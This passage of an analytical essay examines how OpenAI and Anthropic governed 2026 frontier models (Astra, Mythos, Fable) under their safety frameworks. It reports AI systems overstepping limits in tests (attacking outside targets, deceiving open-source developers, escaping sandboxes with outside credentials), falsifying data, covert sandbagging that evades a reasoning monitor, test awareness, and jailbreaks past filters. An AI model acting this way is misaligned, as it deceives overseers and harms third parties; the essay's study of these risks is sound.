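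Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Two other writers on AI policy agreed, according to Gallagher's Midas Project article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

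If the critics are right, this was a reinterpretation. Gallagher describes a similar one at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week after publishing that rule, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test, arguing that the rule did not apply to coding models.

The complaint had produced no official finding when Nolan reported on it. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In May, OpenAI (2026) addressed its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework. By the time OpenAI released Astra, a similar lapse under the Preparedness Framework would therefore probably have been harder to pursue.

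### The pauses of August

During testing in July 2026, OpenAI models other than Astra compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring.

On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model weights, and let the rest continue. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that,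 according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay. Axios also said this might be the first time a frontier lab had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk. OpenAI never suggested that it might withhold Astra for good, and three days later Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the company would eventually release the model.

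The framework's instruction is to "halt", but OpenAI halted only part of the work. Two readings of the text would allow this. "Cannot rule out" may not amount to a finding that the model has reached the threshold, or the stricter controls may themselves be the Critical standard that OpenAI had to specify. OpenAI did not say in its August posts which reading it adopted.

OpenAI reported on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to gather the evidence OpenAI wanted before restarting the large one. A "significant number" of other jobs were waiting for engineers to move them into the secured environment, and the engineers were moving safety research first.

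OpenAI also said that automated monitors read the model's reasoning and actions during this work, and call staff if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, so the update it had expected to make before reaching Critical was still to come.

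OpenAI proposed that California expand its requirements so that other companies would face similar demands. Fortune (2026) quoted Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that rivals might find the cost harder to absorb. A rich lab might want a rule that binds everyone out of caution, or because it would hurt smaller competitors more, and the proposal alone does not show which motive is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping", as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) put it.

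On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, after putting its new requirements in place. Four days later it published *Path to Astra* (2026), which confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The public learned of the rating and the clearance together, and had two days to respond before the launch. The release came 27 days after the first notice.

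### What Astra can do, with and without its safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the launch, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The first four rows of the table come from tests of the models' abilities. The other rows show how often each model completed security tasks with the public's default access and with access through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

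| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking into software of the kind OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long, multi-step attacks (solved at least once) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Writing a working demonstration of an attack, default access | 5% | 2.4% |
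| The same, with Daybreak Blue | 90% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences, default access | 8% | 7.4% |
| The same, with Daybreak Blue | 66% | 76.9% |

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it without suggesting ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. On the operating system, it found a way to gain higher privileges within 12 hours. Astra also scored 100 per cent on the public test ExploitBench, but OpenAI discounts this result because the model may have remembered some of the older flaws. In a test using flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, Astra still did much better than Sol and also exploited two previously unknown flaws.

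The security company Irregular, which ran the tests in the third and fourth rows, reported less clear-cut results. Astra's successes included unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical refers to hardened systems, so OpenAI could have cited this result to avoid the label. To its credit, it relied on its own experts' findings and applied the label.

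The other rows show how much the release depends on controlling access. By default, Astra gives the public slightly less help with attacks than Sol did, although it is more capable. With Daybreak Blue, it writes a working demonstration in 92 per cent of cases, because defenders use these to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Anyone who joined the programme under false pretences or stole a member's account would get much the same help. OpenAI requires individual members to use stronger account security and says it is taking steps to restrict access in high-risk jurisdictions. It also keeps some limits for vetted users, and even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

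An attacker could also try a jailbreak. Without the filters OpenAI adds in its products, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI generated the attacks to defeat earlier models, although half came from an attacking program that had played no part in Astra's training. Four private companies tested the complete system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that obtained help with attacks, and it says it has added protections against them.

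### What the outside testers concluded

OpenAI also has to consider what a model this capable might do without a malicious user. In one test, researchers gave Astra and Sol extremely hard security tasks and planted a tempting target outside the assignment. Sol attacked the target in 55.4 per cent of cases at its highest effort, and Astra never did. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation, its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol.

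The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs and attacked open-source software projects, writing malicious code for them and inventing identities to deceive their developers. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. The institute looked closely at the runs most likely to go wrong and found that Astra had always considered in its reasoning what the task allowed, and often went ahead regardless. In a separate test, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

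Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests AI models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned, because it had had little time and Astra often recognised that it was being tested. Its output mentioned this in 41.1 per cent of samples at the lower of two high effort settings, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, an older model. At the higher setting, labelled "max", Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent.

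A model that recognises a test may behave well because of it, which makes good results weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. Bad results may also be weaker evidence. The UK institute notes that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and that its attacks would reveal less about its real-world behaviour if it attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake. This is only partly reassuring, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

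OpenAI tried to correct for test awareness when it replayed employees' tasks. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol in 2.8 per cent. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model had shown it, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. But this method removes only the cases in which a model puts its awareness into words, and Astra can do more than Sol without writing its reasoning down. The UK institute estimated that Astra could solve competition mathematics problems about 31 minutes long with no written reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol.

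OpenAI's experiments on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test, raise a more general problem for safety frameworks. Researchers told both Sol and Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch a model that sandbagged covertly. Astra was following instructions, though, so the experiment does not show that it would sandbag on its own. Sandbagging could not have made Astra's cyber rating too low, since OpenAI had already chosen the highest level. It is a bigger concern for Astra's other ratings, which were High for biological and chemical risks and below High for speeding up AI research, because both depend partly on test results.

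OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It says it will not accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but gives no figure for the limit. On 9 September, six days after the launch, it added a fuller warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable.

### The case for release

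OpenAI argues that defenders should be able to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. It planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, then extend access through Daybreak Blue as it gained confidence in the safeguards. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the testers protect critical infrastructure and include the US government. OpenAI declined to name the others. It also regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so the defenders whose needs justify the access are also customers it is courting, though their needs may be just as real.

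This argument supports access for defenders better than it supports release to the public. OpenAI could have given Astra only to vetted organisations. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, for everyone else, the company blocked functions such as creating exploits but allowed work such as secure code review. The public version is therefore of limited use for advanced defence. The wider release gave OpenAI a better general product. By the end of September, Astra was also running "dots", the company's always-on personal agents.

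The case for the public release therefore rests on the default safeguards being good enough. As evidence, OpenAI cites the model's low rate of helping with attacks, its better resistance to jailbreaks, its improved behaviour in OpenAI's own tests, and a new monitor that watches for misalignment while customers use the model. The monitor can pause or end a task, but because it runs alongside the model, it may intervene only after harm has occurred. Some requests from customers' software reach it as isolated pieces, which it can check but cannot pause automatically. OpenAI discloses these limitations. It also expects the safeguards to interrupt legitimate work more often than it would like, and intends to loosen them over time.

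### A condition that OpenAI set and judged itself

OpenAI wrote the condition for releasing Astra, decided that it had met that condition, and stood to profit from the decision. The words "sufficiently minimize" leave it a lot of discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, calls even the High standard "super vague" and finds it unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI had published no standard for Critical. The full report on Astra's safeguards is also confidential, understandably, because parts of it could help attackers. Outside testers contributed findings on particular risks, but OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. The UK institute said that it made no claim about how well Astra could be monitored overall.

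Gallagher compares this with financial auditing, where companies do not write the accounting rules they are audited against. In the United States, an independent board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that policymakers should not define technical standards for AI because the technology is changing too fast. Gallagher accepts that Ball is probably right about policymakers, and favours expert bodies that the government would license and oversee. Such a body could have defined the standard for Critical models before OpenAI had one to sell.

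OpenAI can answer that it behaved better than the objection would predict. It gave its own model the most serious rating available, accepted a delay and published results that its critics can use against it. It may have been willing to do this partly because the Critical rating delayed the release by only weeks, rather than causing the pause of years that Karnofsky feared at Anthropic, since OpenAI itself could decide when the safeguards were good enough. This probably made it easier to rate Astra honestly, but it also shifted the commercial pressure onto the judgement about safeguards, which outsiders have much less evidence to check.

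## Anthropic's Mythos and Fable: one model sold under two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, three months before OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic began selling one model in two versions. The public can buy Claude Fable, which has filters that block high-risk requests about hacking and biology. Vetted organisations can get Claude Mythos, which has some of those filters lifted. The launch system card calls them "two configurations" of a single model (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has kept the arrangement through two upgrades, and its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), again describes the two as the same underlying model.

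### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic had refused to sell an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it said Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google were among these partners, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic agreed to cover the first $100 million of the partners' costs. After that, *Mythical monster* reported, it planned to charge them five times the price of Opus, its best model until then.

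Anthropic hoped to offer the same abilities to all its users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Like OpenAI with Astra, it set this condition itself and would judge when it had been met. Its published rules may not have required it to wait. When it released the stronger Mythos 5.1 in September, it placed even that model in the lower cyber-risk category of its Frontier Compliance Framework, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating in the same week, but the two ratings are hard to compare because each company wrote its own definitions.

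The safeguards then arrived quickly. On 28 May Anthropic reported "swift progress" on them and promised a general release within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June it added about 150 partners in more than fifteen countries. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, said that Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop" robust enough safeguards. A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5 and called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

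The two statements can be reconciled. Anthropic had written that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable's first filters were not precise. They sent most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, called this handover "the core of why we have been able to release Fable", according to the Financial Express article *What is Claude Fable 5?*. Anthropic chose to release Fable with these filters rather than wait for better ones. It said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

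It has loosened them since, and more organisations can now apply for the version without them.

| 2026 | Who had a version with the cyber filters lifted | What the public had |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 partners, with Mythos Preview | Weaker Claude models |
| Early June | About 200 partners, soon with Mythos 5 | Fable 5, which could not be used to look for flaws |
| September | A set of US organisations, with Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1, which may look for flaws but not write attacks |
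| November | Organisations that pass vetting, with Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2, with about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 |

### How vetted access works

Every request to Fable passes through classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. They cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, an Opus model answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user. In June this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

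The cyber filters in Fable 5 covered exploiting flaws and the other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. Since September, the public version has been allowed to look for vulnerabilities, but it still hands over requests to write exploits, test a network's defences by attacking them, or scan compiled programs for flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Anthropic considers the latest filters as robust as the previous ones, although they block much less.

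Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program if the filters obstruct their legitimate defensive work, according to *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Any paying customer is eligible, from an individual subscriber to a large company, and so are people who use Claude through a cloud provider, according to *Cyber Verification Program*. Applicants describe the work they want to do through an online portal. In September Anthropic told one successful applicant in an e-mail, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that it had adjusted the safeguards on the listed accounts "to allow for the cyber use cases you described". The safety of this arrangement must depend a good deal on whether the applicant's description is true and whether Anthropic notices when the work changes.

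At first the programme had a single level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October it has had three levels and has included Mythos. Under the earlier rules, approval did not unlock work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that an approved company using Claude through the developer console must choose which of its workspaces get the new settings. The company can therefore keep those settings away from staff who don't need them. Biologists apply to a separate programme that Anthropic developed with the US government, which leaves the other safeguards in place.

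Some customers get help from Mythos without this vetting. Those on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 to run Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs. They see the flaws and the suggested patches but cannot use the model freely. It refuses to carry out attacks, and a person has to approve each repair, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. This gives defenders much of what they want while keeping the most dangerous functions away from them. A dishonest customer could presumably still scan open-source software that other people run and keep the results.

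The third control, after the filters and the vetting, is a record of what customers do. In June Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had allowed them to have no data kept. It promised to delete nearly all of the data after that, to log every time a person looked at it, and not to train new models on it. Anthropic said it needed the records to catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

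Customers objected, and Anthropic designed a system in which the data stays on the customer's own cloud storage. Automated monitors still check it, but by default the customer does any human review. In November that system was still in private testing and had no fixed release date. Until it is ready, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already have a no-retention agreement can keep that agreement while they use Mythos 5.2. So some of the customers with the fewest filters are also those whose data Anthropic keeps for the shortest time. Anthropic presumably trusts them more because it has vetted them, but in June it applied the retention rule to its vetted partners too.

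Withdrawing access is technically simple because customers never receive the model weights. Anthropic can change an account's settings or switch the model off. In June it withdrew access for everyone to comply with a government order, then restored Mythos for a set of US organisations first. But anyone who has already found a flaw with the model still knows about it after losing access.

### Where the arrangement leaked

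An unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company. Anthropic described its new safeguards at length in its June launch announcement but did not mention this incident. Fable's filters would not have helped, because Mythos does not have them. Selective access relies on Anthropic and every partner keeping intruders out, which becomes harder as the number of partners grows from 50 to 200 and beyond.

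Anyone can use Fable, so its filters have to withstand jailbreaks. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, and found none, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Soon after the launch, someone found a narrower jailbreak. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for customers, apparently reported it, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*.

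Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other companies' public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that narrow jailbreaks are inevitable. The reply is persuasive about this jailbreak, but it weakens the case for the original filter, because if those models could find the same flaws freely, Fable's filter was not protecting anyone from them. In September Anthropic allowed every Fable user to look for vulnerabilities, which had required the jailbreak in June.

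Dangerous capabilities can also spread, more slowly, through distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says that copiers do this on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts, and that the resulting models can have Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The techniques it now uses in Fable 5.2 had earlier cut the data copiers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. Copiers can still collect the rest, and those who copy Fable's programming skill may also get some of its hacking skill.

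Vetting also does not limit what the model may do without being asked. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment), and most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. This is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested, which makes its figure harder to trust.

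### What the ability is worth

Most customers probably buy Fable for ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, against 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's next model down, and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 had scored 17.9 per cent. Stripe, a payments company, used Fable 5 to make a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job Anthropic says would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

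The gain in finding flaws is smaller but still valuable. In a test on 1,829 previously published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3 per cent. Mozilla, which had already used Mythos Preview on Firefox, reported that version 5.2 roughly doubled version 5.1's discovery figures, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. A security firm that Anthropic did not name found that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos discovered. All these results come from Anthropic or its customers.

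Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that keeping Mythos from the public between February and June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. If such a lead is worth roughly $20 million a day, as it was for the invented lab, four months of it would be worth more than $2 billion. But Amodei wrote this after the delay, in the month when Anthropic published its plans to sell shares, and only the company knows when it could otherwise have launched.

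### Caution, publicity and revenue

The first reason to take Anthropic at its word is that the model's cyber capabilities are real. In May the UK AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on two simulated networks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it succeeded in six of ten attempts on one network and three of ten on the other, which no model had completed before. Google also joined Project Glasswing, although as a direct competitor it had little reason to help Anthropic with publicity. The delay also gave the partners time to make repairs and Anthropic time to build filters. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of newer frontier models until its misuse filters improve, so it is still applying, at least in part, the condition it set in April.

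Staged release puts everybody left out at a disadvantage. Chris Boehm of Zero Networks, a security company, argued in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that an ability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry. A small hospital or water company outside the programme had to defend itself without the tool. Anthropic chose who got it, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that the two companies now help to decide which defenders have the best equipment.

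Sceptics regard the episode as advertising. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, notes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after it called the model too dangerous, and that two months later the danger had apparently passed. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that in June Amodei cited Mythos Preview as evidence that frontier models need binding regulation, and that Anthropic filed a draft for its stock market listing the same month.

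The test results give the sceptics some support. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* pooled the available cyber tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was only about three weeks ahead of the trend. On CyberGym, the test with the most data, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that some sceptics also point to OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5, which caused no catastrophe. That is weak evidence, because safeguards may have helped prevent one and attackers need time. But if a rival's model was nearly as good, withholding Mythos gave defenders a shorter head start than the April announcement suggested.

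A model can be on trend and still be dangerous, though, if the trend is steep. Restricting Mythos would also have been an expensive way to get publicity, because Anthropic had a finished product that people wanted to buy. David Bau, a computer scientist, recalls in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026) that OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 felt like theatre because OpenAI had nothing at stake. Anthropic's caution probably did have marketing value, but a company may enjoy such attention without having invented the reason for its caution. Limited computing power may have been another reason for the restriction. Mythos Preview cost customers more than twice as much as Fable 5, and even in June Anthropic lacked the computing power to promise subscribers Fable for more than two weeks.

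Commercial interest is a better explanation than caution or publicity for why Anthropic kept the dangerous ability in a model for the public. Anthropic has added customers for the ability at every step, through Glasswing, the verification programmes, Claude Security and security companies that build Mythos into their own tools. It charges the same price for Mythos as for Fable, so it earns no premium on the riskier version, but it can sell a single model to two markets.

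Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, makes a broader version of this point. It accepts that Mythos was probably dangerous enough to justify a careful launch and that Anthropic sincerely believes its reasons, but observes that safety measures such as keeping 30 days of customer data and limiting help to rivals building AI keep turning out to be good for business. If so, asking whether Anthropic is motivated by safety or money may not tell us much. Only choices in which safety costs the company a lot would separate the two motives, and the four-month delay is the best example so far.

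### Why Anthropic did not take the ability out

Anthropic could have tried to build a model good at programming and bad at hacking. A developer can filter hacking material out of the text it trains a model on, or train a finished model to lose a skill, which researchers call unlearning. If either method worked, it would deal with several of the leaks at once, because no jailbreak or stolen login can bring out an ability the model doesn't have.

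Finding a security flaw is mostly ordinary programming. A model has to read code, work out how it handles input its author did not expect, and run the program to check, as a programmer does when fixing a crash. If Anthropic removed every discussion of memory errors and faulty login checks from the training text, the model would probably make more of those mistakes in its own code and be worse at fixing them in other people's. If it removed only attack code and hacking manuals, a capable model could probably work out much of what was missing.

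A biology test gives some support to that second worry. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It had not explicitly trained them for the task, yet the Mythos-class models did better than AI systems specialised in proteins. Their training data presumably included plenty of general biology, so this was not a test of data filtering. But the result suggests that an ability can emerge from knowledge that no list of dangerous topics would include.

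Anthropic has tried something close to removal on another skill, research that speeds up the development of AI. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it planned to weaken the model's answers to people building large language models, without telling them. This would have affected an estimated 0.03 per cent of traffic. Anthropic dropped the secrecy, and Fable instead openly passed such requests to Opus 4.8. For version 5.2, Anthropic went further and, during training, limited the model's gains in some of these skills, including designing better language models and making AI chips run faster. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says that the new model is roughly equal to Opus 5.5 in those areas and that related skills, such as coding, did not suffer.

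This is the best evidence from the Mythos line that a developer can hold back one technical skill without damaging related ones, and it counts against the claim that removing a skill must ruin a coding model. But Anthropic prevented an improvement, which may be easier than erasing something a model has already learned, and it made the measurements itself. The same method would also leave much of the hacking risk in place, since a version of Mythos 5.2 held to the level of Opus 5.5 would still find about 81 per cent of the known flaws in Anthropic's test. Anthropic would still need the cyber filters it already puts on Opus 5.5, and the vetting of security teams, who must apply to have those filters reduced.

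Filters also make the product worse. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and the same model sold as Mythos scored 60.9, probably because the filters passed some tasks to Opus. On a related test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored less than one point below Mythos. But Anthropic can lift a filter for a single customer and restore it the next day. If it had removed the ability from its only top model, it would have had nothing to offer Mozilla. Training a second model that kept the ability would have meant paying for both and still having to guard the dangerous one.

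## Anthropic's 14-day wait on using new models for its own research

The filters, vetting and records around Mythos apply to Anthropic's customers. Its own researchers use new models before any customer does, including unreleased ones, and they use them to build the next models. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced a small limit on this internal use. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff will not use that model for capabilities research, which aims to make future models more able.

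In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's measures as first, voluntary steps towards a law he would like the United States to pass. Three of the measures slow the company down.

| Step | What stops | What carries on | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Capabilities research with the new model | Safety and security work with the new model, and all research with older ones | 14 days after training, though Anthropic may lengthen the wait |
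| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model, planned for November | Smaller-scale research | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sales of models already on the market | When Anthropic is better at flagging misuse |

Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident caused the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has used the time to move dozens of engineers from capabilities work to areas such as security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It has also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it trains sensitive models on isolated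 groups of computers to make their weights harder to steal.

The release pause does not stop Anthropic from using a model internally. After the 14-day wait, the model can still help build its successor, so a long pause would widen the gap between the models the public knows and those inside the company. Anthropic separately delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

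### What Anthropic would lose without its own models

Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merges into its systems, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported. Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent.

Figures like these overstate the company's dependence, because writing code is only part of research. In a discussion of an essay by Kwa, a researcher at METR, one reader pointed out that if coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half cannot go any faster, even instant coding would at most double what the researcher gets done.

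METR tried to measure the effect on the company as a whole. From 12 August to 29 October, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published a week later, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

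Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmark scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. It attributed about 80 per cent of it to Anthropic's use of AI, but called that share very uncertain and thought other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

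METR cautions that the index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

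Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. But the polls show how staff see the tool they must go without for 14 days under the new rule.

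A rough estimate from METR's central figures is that Anthropic would lose more than a third of its current speed if it gave up AI altogether. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. No company in a close race is likely to accept that voluntarily, and Amodei does not propose it, because his researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

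### A threshold at a factor of two

The estimate of two matters particularly to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy defines a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". The company reaches this threshold when its progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Reaching it is one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review of a Risk Report.

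In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

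The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but with that much uncertainty, an estimate of 1.97 is almost no evidence that the company was below the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

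By early November Anthropic had moved closer to this view, writing in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic-acceleration threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the redacted parts. The 14-day wait followed within the month. However, the announcement does not tie the wait to the threshold, and Amodei had been calling for slower progress since September.

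### A new model every 60 days

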